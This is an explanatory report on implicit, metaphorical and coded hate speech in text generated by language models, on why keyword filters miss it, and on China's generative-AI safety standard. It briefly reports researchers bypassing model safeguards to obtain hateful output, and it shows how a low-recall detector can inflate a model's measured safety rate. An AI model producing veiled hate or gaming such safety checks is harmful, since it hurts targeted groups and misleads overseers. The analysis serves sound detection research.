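# Detecting implicit and metaphorical hate in text written by AI models, and why keyword filters miss it

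## What implicit hate is and how generated text is filtered

Implicit hate speech demeans a group of people without any single word stating the hostility. *Implicitly Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder, 2021) quotes a question from the web about why so many [group] "mushroom out of the ground" these days. "Mushroom" is an ordinary verb that people also use for coffee shops and start-ups, but applied to a group of people it likens them to a fungus that spreads uninvited. A keyword filter misses the insult because none of the individual words are forbidden.

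Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce hateful text quickly and in bulk. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that bots running on GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a message board notorious for racism, published 15,000 posts on that board in a single day, about a tenth of its traffic. The researchers also asked six general-purpose LLMs for text about 34 identity groups. They judged 3,641 of the 7,838 usable answers hateful, though 3,301 of those came from models whose safeguards they had bypassed. Companies that train models, run chatbots or host posts use automatic filters to screen out such text. The practical question is how much those filters catch when the hostility is only implied.

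### Hate, humiliation, and what makes either implicit

Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, religion, gender or disability. International human rights law has no universal definition of it, according to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*. The UN's working definition leaves out remarks about states, religious leaders and tenets of faith. *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages* (Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues, 2023) follows Meta's policy in drawing a similar line, counting attacks on people but not criticism of immigration policy. This line is sensible, but implied hostility is hardest to judge close to it, since a writer can attack believers while appearing to discuss a belief.

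Humiliating content is text that presents a person or group as inferior, ridiculous or less than human, with or without a call to act against them. The Council of Europe's *Combating Hate Speech* (2022), a recommendation to member states, covers it fairly clearly, because its definition includes expression that merely denigrates people for who they are. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, built a severity scale that runs from supportive speech through neutral mentions to bias, hostility, dehumanization, violence and genocide. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which describes the same scale, places humiliation between insult and dehumanization, which puts it in the middle of the hateful half, well short of a threat.

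AI companies' rules differ in how clearly they cover ridicule of a group. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) collects the category definitions of 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks. Meta's Llama Guard forbids responses that "demean or dehumanize" people for personal characteristics. OpenAI's moderation categories cover content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate". NVIDIA's Aegis lists demeaning sentiments under hate but uses the word "humiliating" only under harassment of individuals. A good-humoured joke that makes [group] look ridiculous easily fits Meta's wording. Whether it fits OpenAI's depends on whether the reader considers ridicule an expression of hate.

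Explicit hate expresses hostility openly, through slurs, threats or insults. Implicit hate has to be inferred, because no single word states it. Most researchers distinguish the two by vocabulary. Ocampo and colleagues, for example, call a message explicit if it uses words with a hateful dictionary meaning. Wiegand and colleagues checked the abusive posts in eight English datasets against a lexicon of abusive words. The share of posts containing at least one such word ranged from 33% to 77% across the datasets. At most, the remaining posts were implicitly abusive, since the lexicon missed some openly abusive words.

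Soft hate is a kind of implicit hate that uses neutral language and appeals to shared values to argue for excluding or blaming a group. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) describes posts that pair a value nobody disputes, such as public safety, with a claim about [group], and leave the reader to conclude that the group should be excluded. The paper contrasts soft hate with "hard" hate, in which it includes even irony and coded language.

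### The forms it takes

Much of the English-language work relies on the typology in *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021). The researchers gathered tweets from the accounts of American hate groups and screened out those with openly hateful keywords. Crowd workers then picked out the implicit hate, and three trained research assistants sorted it into six classes. White grievance casts the majority as the real victim of racism. Incitement celebrates the in-group's power or praises known hate groups. Inferiority language ranks one group below another. The other classes are irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats and intimidation. Among the 4,153 tweets in the first round, grievance made up 35%, incitement 28% and stereotypes 25%. Inferiority made up only 6%, irony 3% and threats barely 1%, so the researchers added more examples of those three.

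Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code*, object that the six classes follow no single criterion. They have a point: "grievance" names what a message says, while "irony" names how it says it. Wei and colleagues sort by rhetorical device instead, into irony, metaphor, pun, argot, abbreviation and idiom. For filtering, the device matters more, because it determines what is on the surface of the text for a program to find. The main forms are these:

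- Metaphor describes [group] in terms that belong to animals, diseases or plants. In the *Latent Hatred* typology most of it falls under inferiority language.
- Irony says one thing and means the reverse. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel*, give the mild example of calling a woman "brave" for wearing a certain outfit.
- Euphemism puts a harsh judgement mildly, often through a negation: [group] are "not very smart".
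- A stereotype stated as fact attributes one trait to every member of a group. The trait can even sound flattering, such as a talent for making money.
- A coded reference points to a group or a hostile idea for readers who know the code and looks harmless to others.
- Insinuation leaves the accusation for the reader to complete, often by asking whether one can really be sure that [group] are peaceful.

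Real messages often combine these forms. Ocampo and colleagues marked 1,238 implicit messages for 18 properties, allowing several per message. About 59% depended on an inference, 49% depended on missing context, 29% used exaggeration and 22% used irony. That share of irony is about seven times the share in *Latent Hatred*, while Wiegand and colleagues found sarcasm in only 0.4% of a sample of 2,500 posts. The studies drew on different sources and also used different counting rules. An ironic stereotype, for example, counts twice if a post can have several labels but only once if it can have just one. Nobody has a dependable figure for how common each form is.

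Wang and colleagues propose another division, based on what a judge needs to know to decide. Some comments can be judged from their wording alone. Others require knowledge of an event or a person, and others require knowledge of the situation in which someone made the remark. "Brave" belongs to the last kind, because a judge who doesn't know the situation can't tell whether it is simply a compliment.

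Disguised spelling differs from implicit hate because the writer does use a hateful word but changes how it looks. Shen and colleagues note that misspelling can defeat detectors, but once a program has restored the spelling, the message is explicit again. This repair doesn't work on the mushroom sentence, which never contained a hateful word. Wei and colleagues, however, count sound-alike substitutes for insults as puns, and therefore as implicit hate, so a good score on their task may partly reflect skill at decoding words.

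### Where a filter can sit

A filter can act on a model's training data, the user's prompt, the model's output, or a published post. Shen and colleagues report that Google has used Perspective, its tool for scoring comments, to filter hate speech out of training data. Filtering training data changes what the model learns, and users never encounter the filter directly.

A filter on the prompt can stop a request before the model answers. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, describes this as a preventive layer, with a further check on the output. The output check can run on the finished answer or token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) as the model generates it. Checking token by token limits how much harmful text the user sees, but it suits slurs better than irony, which may only become clear in the last few words.

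The last place a filter can sit is the platform where someone posts the text. A filter there screens both human and machine writing, usually without identifying which is which. Developers also use the same detectors to measure how toxic a model's output is. For example, OpenAI ran its moderation tool over GPT-4's output before launch to estimate how much toxic text the model produced. When a detector used this way misses hateful text, the model appears less toxic than it is.

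### What goes in and what comes out

Most filtering of generated text relies on four tools. One is the keyword filter, also called a lexical filter, which compares a text with a fixed list of words or phrases and blocks or flags the text if it finds a match. It needs no training, and anyone can inspect the list.

An encoder classifier is a fairly small language model, such as BERT, trained on labelled examples to output a hate or toxicity score. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) uses a typical arrangement, in which an encoder turns each post into 768 numbers that represent its meaning and a small neural network maps those numbers to "hate" or "not hate". The basic version takes only the post as input. When a classifier outputs a score, the operator has to choose a threshold above which the text counts as hateful.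 Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hate.

A guard model is a language model trained to judge prompts, answers or both against a list of forbidden content categories. It typically labels the text safe or unsafe, sometimes with "controversial" in between, and often names the category. Llama Guard has 14 categories, including hate. Size does not cleanly separate guard models from encoder classifiers. *GLiGuard* (2026) does a guard model's job with an encoder of 0.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the guard models in its comparison have 7 to 27 billion.

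An LLM judge is a general-purpose LLM prompted to decide whether a text breaks a rule. The prompt contains both the rule and the text, and another program must interpret the words or numbers that the LLM returns. The prompt in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) assigns the model the role of safety agent, defines the harm categories and requires a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each. Wei and colleagues ask the model only whether a sentence is implicit hate speech or neutral speech. An operator can change an LLM judge's rule by editing the prompt, whereas an encoder classifier generally needs new labelled examples and further training.

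### When the author is a model

Much of the usual guidance on judging hate speech assumes a human speaker. The Council of Europe tells authorities to weigh, among other factors, the speaker's intent, role and status in society. A model has no social standing and no record of earlier posts. There is also no settled way to establish what, if anything, it intended.

This affects more than punishment, because some definitions depend on intent. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), a study of dog whistles (coded references in political speech), reports that scholars disagree about whether a dog whistle has to be deliberate. If it does, a model's output may not count as one even when it reproduces the code perfectly. Most safety taxonomies avoid this question by judging the text. Egal and Taskin found 144 categories defined clearly enough to classify. Of these, 104 describe the model's output and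 25 describe what the user is trying to do.

The company running the model can see the prompt, which a platform moderator rarely can. Shen and colleagues found a custom chatbot in OpenAI's store with the name "Hate" and the description "A bot that hates everything". Its suggested opening prompts included a request for a Facebook post, so its purpose was clear before the model generated any text. The company can also check an answer before showing it, so that nobody sees text that fails the check.

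Both advantages disappear once someone copies the answer onto a social network. The platform's filter then has the post, and perhaps the surrounding thread and the account's history, but not the prompt. The surrounding conversation can change whether people judge a post abusive. Brook and Markov cite an earlier study in which 18% of posts were labeled abusive without that context, but 10% when annotators could see it.

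### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 generated texts, of which 100 are hateful, and flags 90. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 30 | 870 | 900 |

Recall is the share of truly hateful texts that the detector flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly hateful: 60 of 90, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags by mistake, 30 of 900, or 3.3%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 1:

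F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.63

Many studies, including *HATEBENCH*, instead report a macro-averaged F1, which averages the F1 for hateful texts with the F1 for harmless ones. This detector's F1 for harmless texts is 0.96, so its macro-averaged F1 is 0.80, which makes it look much better. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, makes it look better still at 93%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

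Precision also depends on how rare hate is. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts are hateful, and recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the detector catches 6 of them and wrongly flags 33 harmless texts, so precision drops from 67% to 15%. Benchmarks in which half the texts are hateful are therefore a poor guide to false alarms in ordinary chatbot traffic.

A single recall figure can also hide how poorly a detector catches implicit hate. If 70 of the original 100 hateful texts were explicit and the detector caught 57 of those, it caught only 3 of the 30 implicit ones. Its overall recall is 60%, but its recall is 81% on explicit hate and 10% on implicit hate.

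## Why a word list cannot recognise implied hostility

A keyword filter works when the hostility is in particular words, such as slurs. Linguists and philosophers have described several ways of conveying hostility without such words, including metaphor, conversational implicature, dogwhistles, and arguments that stop short of their conclusion. All of them rely partly on what the reader already knows or believes, which a program that compares text with a list cannot access. They differ considerably in how much the exact wording matters, which determines how much a better list could help.

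### Metaphor and dehumanization

In *Metaphors We Live By*, first published in 1980, Lakoff and Johnson (2003) argue that metaphor is a way of thinking, though most people see it as decoration. They describe its essence as "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". Their standard example is argument as war. English speakers attack positions, defend claims and shoot down objections, and Lakoff and Johnson think they also conduct arguments partly as fights, with winners and losers.

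*The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor* (Lakoff, 1993) defines metaphor more exactly, as a mapping, in roughly the mathematical sense, from a source domain to a target domain. In "love is a journey", the lovers correspond to travellers, the relationship to their vehicle, their common goals to destinations, and their difficulties to obstacles on the road. Knowledge about journeys then carries over to love. Travellers in a stuck vehicle can get it moving again, stay where they are or abandon it, so a lover who says "we're stuck" brings to mind the same options for the relationship.

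The same analysis works for the sentence "[group] are flooding into the country". The source domain is water and the target domain is the arrival of [group]. The correspondences are roughly these:

- The water corresponds to the people arriving.
- The land it enters corresponds to the country.
- The rising water level corresponds to the number of arrivals.
- Flood damage corresponds to harm to the people who already live there.
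- A flood wall corresponds to the border.

The metaphor carries over ordinary knowledge about floods: they are dangerous, nobody can negotiate with them, and the sensible response is to keep them out. *When People are Floods* (Mendelsohn and Budak, 2025), a study of metaphors in American tweets about immigration, describes the same logic. Water metaphors present the country as a container under threat, which suggests reinforcing it, for instance through border security. Vermin and parasite metaphors make extermination seem a plausible response. The sentence about flooding does not call for a wall, but a reader who accepts the comparison already has most of the argument for one.

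A metaphor also hides whatever doesn't fit it. Lakoff and Johnson point out that people who treat an argument as a battle can lose sight of the cooperation involved. Describing migrants as a flood leaves out their families, their jobs and their reasons for travelling, which are the facts most likely to make a reader sympathetic.

Leaving those facts out is one way to dehumanize people. The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes two forms of dehumanization. One likens people to animals by denying them traits such as self-control and refinement. The other likens them to machines or objects by denying them warmth, emotion and individuality. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith uses the word more narrowly, to mean thinking of other people as subhuman creatures. Vermin metaphors fit both Haslam's account and Smith's. The flood metaphor is harder to classify, because water is neither a creature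 nor quite a machine, but Mendelsohn and Budak include it among the dehumanizing metaphors they study. The attitude Smith describes is also hard to detect with a word list, because a writer can hold it while using ordinary nouns, and can call a friend a pig without holding it.

It is unclear how much such metaphors change people's minds. Lakoff and Johnson claim that when President Carter described the energy crisis as a war, the metaphor "constituted a license for policy change". The experiments that Mendelsohn and Budak review give this view mixed support. In one, animal metaphors increased support for restricting immigration, and in another, water metaphors increased support for a border wall. Elsewhere, animal and war metaphors reduced support for anti-immigration policies, perhaps because readers notice an inflammatory comparison and scrutinise the message. If so, the mild metaphors,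 which a word list is least likely to include, may be more persuasive.

What matters most for filtering in Lakoff's theory is that the mapping is primary and the words are secondary. "Dead-end street", "crossroads" and "on the rocks" all express one metaphor. Speakers can also extend it with new expressions that listeners understand at once. Lakoff's example is a song lyric about driving in the fast lane on the freeway of love, although neither "fast lane" nor "freeway" is an established word for anything romantic. Similarly, someone who thinks of [group] as a flood can write about a tide or a burst dam. Mendelsohn and Budak add that a message can evoke a metaphor through its broader logic without using any word from the source domain. A list of expressions already in use can't capture the mapping that lets people produce new ones.

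### Implicature and irony

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how people mean more than they say. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating by giving enough information, saying what they believe, staying relevant and speaking clearly. When a remark seems to break one of these expectations, listeners look for a further meaning that would make sense of it, which Grice called a conversational implicature.

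Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, discusses how George W. Bush made a point of declaring his opposition to the Dred Scott decision, the 1857 ruling that no black person could be a US citizen. Practically everyone opposes that ruling, so the remark looks irrelevant. A listener who assumes it is relevant may recall that opponents of abortion often discuss Dred Scott, sometimes as an example of a Supreme Court decision that needed overturning, and conclude that Bush opposes abortion too. Saul offers this as one possible explanation, and other philosophers dispute it.

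A question can insinuate something hostile about a group without using a hostile word. For example, "Can we really be sure that [group] are peaceful?" has a point only if there is some reason for doubt, so a reader who assumes that the writer has a point supplies the reason. The only evaluative word in the question is "peaceful", which is a compliment. If someone objects, the writer can reply that it was only a question. Grice regarded this as typical of conversational implicatures, which a speaker can cancel without contradicting the words used.

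On Grice's account, irony is a special case in which the speaker says something so obviously at odds with what they believe that the listener infers roughly the opposite. Ironic insults therefore often use words of praise, such as "brave" for a woman's choice of outfit. A word list would have to include compliments to catch these insults, and it still could not distinguish them from sincere praise.

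### Dogwhistles

*Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology* (McCready, 2020) gives several American examples of dogwhistles, the coded references of political speech. In his 2003 State of the Union address, Bush used the phrase "wonder-working power". Most listeners heard a vaguely religious platitude, but some Christians recognised a phrase closely tied to their worship of Jesus. In 2014, Representative Paul Ryan spoke of men not working "in our inner cities", and many people took this as a remark about African American neighbourhoods.

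McCready classes Bush's phrase as an identifying dogwhistle, which reveals what kind of person the speaker is, and Ryan's as an enriching dogwhistle, which also adds something to the message. Everyone understands "inner cities" to mean a place, but some people also understand it to mean a racial group.

Unlike the hostility in a slur, the hostility in a dogwhistle is not part of the word's dictionary meaning, so even a good dictionary would not contain it. McCready gives two reasons for this distinction. First, many people know what "welfare" means without knowing its racial associations, but nobody knows what a slur means without knowing that it is derogatory. Second, someone who has said "welfare" can coherently claim to have nothing against the group associated with it, which they could not do after using a slur.

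McCready also rejects the view that dogwhistles are ordinary Gricean implicatures, and so disagrees with Saul's suggestion about Dred Scott. On that view, listeners search for a hidden meaning because the remark seems irrelevant. But it seems irrelevant to listeners who don't know the code, while those who know it find the remark relevant immediately because that is how their side talks about abortion. Henderson and McCready also argue in their book *Signaling without Saying* (2024) that dogwhistles need a different model from both slurs and standard implicatures.

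Their alternative treats a choice of words as evidence about the speaker. A listener updates by Bayes' rule, where a "persona" is a type of person the speaker might be:

P(persona | message) ∝ P(persona) × P(message | persona)

Suppose two listeners hear the same coded phrase, and both start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the speaker is hostile to [group]. The first has often heard the code, and believes that hostile speakers use the phrase 30% of the time and other speakers 1% of the time. After hearing it, this listener puts the chance of hostility at 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.009), or about 77%. The second believes that everyone uses the phrase 1% of the time, so the estimate stays at 10%. Their estimates differ because of their past experience of who uses the phrase, which is not in the text that a filter checks.

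The model also accounts for why speakers use dogwhistles. McCready calculates a speaker's benefit by adding up every listener's approval or disapproval of the persona they detect. A dogwhistle benefits the speaker when the people who recognise it approve and the people who would disapprove don't notice it.

Saul argues that some dogwhistles work on people who don't recognise them. She calls these covert, and describes an experiment by Hurwitz and Peffley on the phrase "inner city". The researchers asked people whether they would rather spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on antipoverty programmes. For one randomly chosen group, the question said "violent inner city criminals". In that group, people with negative racial stereotypes were more likely to favour prisons, and racial liberals were more likely to oppose them. Without the words "inner city", racial attitudes were unrelated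 to the answers.

Saul describes another experiment that poses a bigger problem for word lists. Valentino and colleagues made several versions of a campaign advertisement criticising wasteful government spending, with the same narration but different pictures. Even with neutral pictures, such as medical files and the Statue of Liberty, watching the advertisement strengthened the link between racial resentment and choice of candidate. The link disappeared when the pictures contradicted the stereotype, for example by showing hard-working black families. A keyword filter run on the script would give the same result for every version.

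Saul also recognises unintentional dogwhistles, which have the same effect even though the people repeating them don't know the code. This category suits generated text fairly well because it doesn't require deciding what a model intended.

### Arguments that leave out their conclusion

Soft hate gets its meaning from reasoning that the reader completes. The Argumentum Model of Topics is a method for writing that reasoning out in full. *Comparing the Argumentum Model of Topics to Other Contemporary Approaches* (Rigotti and Greco Morasso, 2010) illustrates it with a conversation in which one person asks whether to travel by train or by car. The other tells them to remember the traffic jams on New Year's Eve and adds that today is their national holiday.

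The reply never mentions trains, but most people would take it as a suggestion to go by train. The model breaks this inference into parts. The datum is the fact that there were traffic jams on New Year's Eve. The endoxon, a term from Aristotle, is an opinion that the relevant public accepts, here that New Year's Eve and today are both big celebrations, when people take a day off and go on trips. Together these yield a first conclusion, that there were jams on a day of the same kind as today. The maxim is a general rule, here that what happened on one occasion may happen on another of the same kind. Applied to the first conclusion, it implies that there may be jams tonight. The maxim belongs to a locus, the type of relation on which the argument relies, and one locus can supply many maxims. The locus here is analogy.

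Su and colleagues, who use this model to generate the texts in SoftHateBench, give a short example of soft hate:

| Part of the argument | Content | Stated in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Endoxon (shared belief) | Groups that increase crime harm the community. | Yes |
| Datum (claim about the group) | [group] increase crime in our town. | Yes |
| Premise | [group] harm our community. | No |
| Locus (type of relation) | From harm to sanction | No |
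| Maxim (rule) | If something causes harm, it should be controlled. | No |
| Standpoint (conclusion) | [group] should be expelled. | No |

The reader first infers the premise from the shared belief and the claim, then infers the conclusion from the premise and the rule. Su and colleagues call both steps defeasible, meaning that they generally hold but new information can overturn them.

The argument's flaws are easy to see when it is written out like this. The claim treats crime as a property of a whole group, when at most some of its members commit any. The rule calls only for control, but the conclusion calls for expulsion. But a reader who fills in the missing steps without noticing is unlikely to check them. Su and colleagues draw here on relevance theory, which holds that people favour conclusions that seem important and take little effort to reach. Conclusions that match an existing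 stereotype take very little effort.

Su and colleagues sharply divide what is stated from what is hidden, whereas Rigotti and Greco Morasso allow shared premises to be either explicit or implicit. In the travel example, the shared belief about celebrations is unstated. A soft-hate text can likewise omit the premise about groups that harm the community, because readers will agree with it anyway. The remaining text is one sentence about crime in a town, and apart from the name of [group], all its words could appear in the minutes of a council meeting.

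### The limit stated formally

Let L be a list of words or phrases, and let F(x) = 1 if the text x contains at least one entry of L, and 0 otherwise. For any class C of hateful texts, the filter's recall is

R(C) = (number of texts in C that contain an entry of L) / (number of texts in C)

The meaning of the texts doesn't appear in this formula. Recall on explicit hate can be high, because people tend to put slurs and open insults on word lists. Recall on implicit hate depends on how researchers define the class. Suppose they count a hateful text as implicit only if it contains no word from a lexicon V of abusive words. If every entry of L is also in V, no implicit text contains an entry of L, so recall is zero however long the list is.

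In the datasets Wiegand and colleagues checked, a filter using only their lexicon would have caught about a third to three quarters of the abusive posts, depending on the dataset.

In practice, an operator's list L won't exactly match the researchers' lexicon V. The filter then catches only the implicitly hateful texts that contain an entry in L but not in V, so its recall on implicit hate will usually be low. Under the looser definition, on which no single word states the hostility, these texts can contain a few more listed words. For example, an insinuating text might quote a slur to disown it. The filter would flag that text, but for a word that has little to do with its hostility.

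One could object that this proves very little. Take any detector, define a class consisting of the texts it misses, and its recall on that class is zero. The objection is fair as far as it goes: a definition can't establish how common implicit hate is, or whether a longer list would catch more of it. A better argument compares texts that share their words:

- Coffee shops are mushrooming.
- [group] are opening coffee shops.
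- [group] are mushrooming.

Only the last sentence is hostile, but every word in it also occurs in one of the harmless sentences. Any single-word entry that flags the hostile sentence therefore flags at least one harmless sentence. The hostility comes from the combination of a target and a source domain, but a list of single words can only detect individual words.

Matching phrases can separate those three sentences, but it can't separate a sincere "brave" from an ironic one when the remarks are identical. No program, including the largest language model, can tell them apart without information about the situation. Better software can help with metaphor, because the combination of words is in the text.

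### Adding ambiguous words

Adding ambiguous words to the list would make the filter flag many harmless outputs. Suppose a chatbot produces a million outputs, and 2,000 contain the word "flood". Most are about rivers, insurance, basements or Bible stories, and in only 20 does the word describe people. These numbers are invented, but the proportions seem reasonable for a general-purpose chatbot.

If all 20 are hateful, adding "flood" to the list gives that entry a precision of 1% (20 / 2,000), so the filter flags 99 harmless texts for each hateful one it catches. The true figure would probably be lower, because Mendelsohn and Budak note that water metaphors appear across the political spectrum and that even writers who favour immigration use them. If half of the 20 come from sympathetic writers, precision falls to 0.5%.

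A low false positive rate can hide a filter's poor precision. The 1,980 false alarms from "flood" are only about 0.2% of all outputs, but many other words can also serve as hostile metaphors. A list of fifty words that each perform like "flood", with no overlap between the texts they flag, would catch 1,000 hateful texts and wrongly flag 99,000 harmless ones. The filter would then flag about one output in ten, and its precision would still be 1%, because that is the precision of each word on the list.

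The operator could send flagged texts to a person or a stronger model instead of blocking them. Low precision would then do less damage, since a false alarm would only lead to a second check. The list would select which texts to examine, and the person or stronger model would judge whether they are hostile. The list would still miss any metaphor whose words are not on it.

### Phrases, patterns and frequent updates

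Defenders of keyword filters can reply that entries don't have to be single words. An entry can be a phrase, or a pattern such as "flood" within five words of a group's name, and someone can update the list every week. For some kinds of implicit hate, this reply is mostly right.

To continue the invented example, suppose the pattern matches 60 of the 2,000 outputs that contain "flood". Fifteen are hostile metaphors, and 45 are about real floods, such as one that destroyed the homes of [group] families. Precision rises from 1% to 25%, a large improvement for so little work, and the filter still catches 15 of the 20 metaphors.

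The remaining errors are harder to remove. Mendelsohn and Budak had trouble with literal uses even with a more sophisticated method, which compared the overall meaning of a tweet with the concept of water. Representing that concept with the bare word "water" gave too much weight to tweets about migrants crossing the sea, so they switched to sample sentences such as "they flood in". They also point out that many posts about a political issue never name the group concerned. A pattern that requires a group's name misses those posts, and one that accepts "they" matches far more harmless text.

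Word lists work best on fixed codes, and McCready's account explains why. A dogwhistle depends on its wording as well as its literal meaning, so a phrase with the same meaning doesn't work as well. For example, "downtown neighborhoods" lacks the effect of "inner city", and "assistance to the poor" lacks the effect of "welfare". Because particular expressions become attached to particular codes, people can collect them. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) presents a glossary of more than 300. When a coded expression has no everyday use, a list entry for it can have high precision and good recall, so a keyword filter is a sensible tool.

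Many codes do have everyday uses, however. Saul's example of "government spending" is among the hardest for a filter, because democracies have to discuss what their governments spend money on. "Inner city" is nearly as hard. A list can easily include these phrases, but it will then flag harmless uses too, which is the same precision problem it had with "flood".

Codes also change. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes an idealized life cycle for dogwhistles, whose phases reflect a trade-off involving the benefit users expect and the expression's deniability. Saul and Drainville, in *Politics and the evolution of the dogwhistle*, argue that dogwhistles evolve along with technology and platforms. List maintainers generally learn about a code once outsiders have begun to recognise it, and by then its users have a reason to move on. Weekly updates shorten this delay but don't remove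 it. The delay may matter less for generated text than for human posts, because a model learns its codes from existing text. A code it reproduces unprompted is probably old enough for someone to have listed it.

Updating the list helps much less with new metaphors and soft hate, where there may be no recurring phrase to add. An operator could write a pattern for the argument about crime, matching the name of [group] near words such as "crime" and "increase". The pattern would catch the example from Su and colleagues, but it would also catch a news report about crimes against [group], a summary of a criminology paper, and a chatbot's explanation of why the claim about [group] is false.

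## What compliance standards and products ask of keyword filters

How much a company relies on keyword filters depends partly on what regulators ask for and what its suppliers sell. China's national standard for generative AI calls for a keyword library with a minimum size. Amazon and Microsoft offer word lists as optional additions to their classifiers. The UK's online safety codes name several detection techniques, but mainly for illegal content other than hate.

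### China's keyword library

The most detailed of these rules are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, better known as GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, universities and state bodies helped draft it. One appendix lists 31 safety risks in five groups. Another describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the provider should update at least once a week.

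| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum keywords for each risk |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| A.1 Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, terrorism, promotion of ethnic hatred | 200 |
| A.2 Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or health | 100 |
| A.3 Commercial violations | 5 | Disclosure of trade secrets | None |
| A.4 Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, harm to mental health | None |
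| A.5 Failings in specialised services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate medical information | None |

The minimums for individual risks add up to 2,500 keywords (8 × 200 + 9 × 100), so the provider decides what the other 7,500 cover. The risks closest to hate speech are the nine kinds of discrimination and the promotion of ethnic hatred, which together require 1,100. A library could therefore meet every minimum with just 11% of its entries about hate and just 100 entries about gender.

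Content that humiliates a group would usually count as discrimination, so the library should cover it. Humiliation of one person fits better under A.4, which includes defamation and harm to another person's mental health, and the library need not cover A.4 at all. This seems reasonable, because people can defame someone with almost any words, but a provider who relied on the library would have little protection against even explicit humiliation of individuals.

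The weekly updates should help with new slurs and fixed codes, but the size of the library matters much less for implicit hate.

These figures all come from an appendix marked "for Reference", but keywords also appear in the standard's main requirements. Providers must filter all training data, and keywords are one suggested method. They must also use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to detect illegal or unhealthy input. If users repeatedly enter such input, providers must take measures such as suspending their service, and must announce this policy. If a provider relied on keywords alone to detect such input, someone researching the history of slurs might lose access for asking about them.

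The requirement for on-device models, which run on a user's own phone or computer, comes closest to allowing a word list as the whole filter. Providers must review generated content with technologies "such as keyword libraries", keep safety logs, and update the library regularly when the device is online. "Such as" allows a small classifier instead, but keyword libraries are the only technique named, so a provider could reasonably conclude that a list is enough.

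### Measuring a model with a word list

The standard also uses keywords to measure how safe a model is. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates it monthly. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions. A separate check, also on at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, uses technical means such as keywords and classification models. In each check, the share of answers free of all 31 risks, called the qualified rate, must be at least 90%.

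The test covers the model's output before any further processing, so a word list used in the test labels answers as good or bad rather than blocking them. Any bad answer the list misses counts as good.

In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 60 are explicitly bad, 90 are implicitly bad and 850 are harmless. A word list finds only the 60 explicit ones, so the measured qualified rate is 94%, which is above the pass mark, although the true rate of 85% is below it.

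More generally, if b is the share of answers that are bad, R is the detector's recall and F is its false positive rate, then

reported rate = 1 − [R × b + F × (1 − b)]

In the example, b is 0.15, R is 0.4 and F is zero, so the reported rate is 0.94. For a given false positive rate, lower recall always produces a higher reported rate. A provider that wants a good score therefore has a reason to choose a detector that misses more, and the wording "such as keywords and classification models" allows it to do so.

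False alarms lower the qualified rate. If the same list also flagged 90 harmless answers, the measured rate would be 85%, equal to the true rate, even though the list would still have missed every implicitly bad answer. A qualified rate is hard to interpret unless someone has also measured the detector's recall and false positive rate.

The human check makes the problem less serious, because a provider has to pass both checks. If the reviewers in the example find all 60 explicit answers, they need to find 41 of the 90 implicit ones to bring the rate below 90%. Trained reviewers could probably do that, even though people often disagree about implicit hate. The standard also asks providers to write procedures and criteria for recognising each of the 31 risks, which should help. This model would most likely pass the technical check and fail the human one.

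The standard's test for training data handles this better. It requires at least 96% of sampled items to pass the human check and at least 98% to pass the technical check. A higher threshold for the technical check makes sense if automated tools tend to miss bad material. The output test sets both thresholds at 90%. If its technical threshold were even 95%, the model in the example would have failed both checks.

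Another weakness, unrelated to keywords, is that the pass mark applies to all 31 risks together, so a model can do badly on a few of them and still pass. The question bank needs only 50 questions for each kind of discrimination and for ethnic hatred, or 500 of its 2,000 questions. A random sample of 1,000 would then contain about 250 of them. A model could give hateful answers to 100 of those 250, answer everything else properly, and score 90%, which is enough to pass even if the detector caught every hateful answer.

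### What else the standard asks for

Besides the keyword library, the standard's appendix describes classification models that cover all 31 risks, including defamation and mental harm, which the library can leave out. People must review at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images. Providers also need enough monitoring staff for the size of the service and a way for the public to complain.

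The standard also limits excessive refusals. Testers ask the model at least 300 questions it should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set must include at least 20 questions on each of several sensitive subjects, among them ethnicity, belief, gender and health, so a model that refused every question naming an ethnic group would probably fail.

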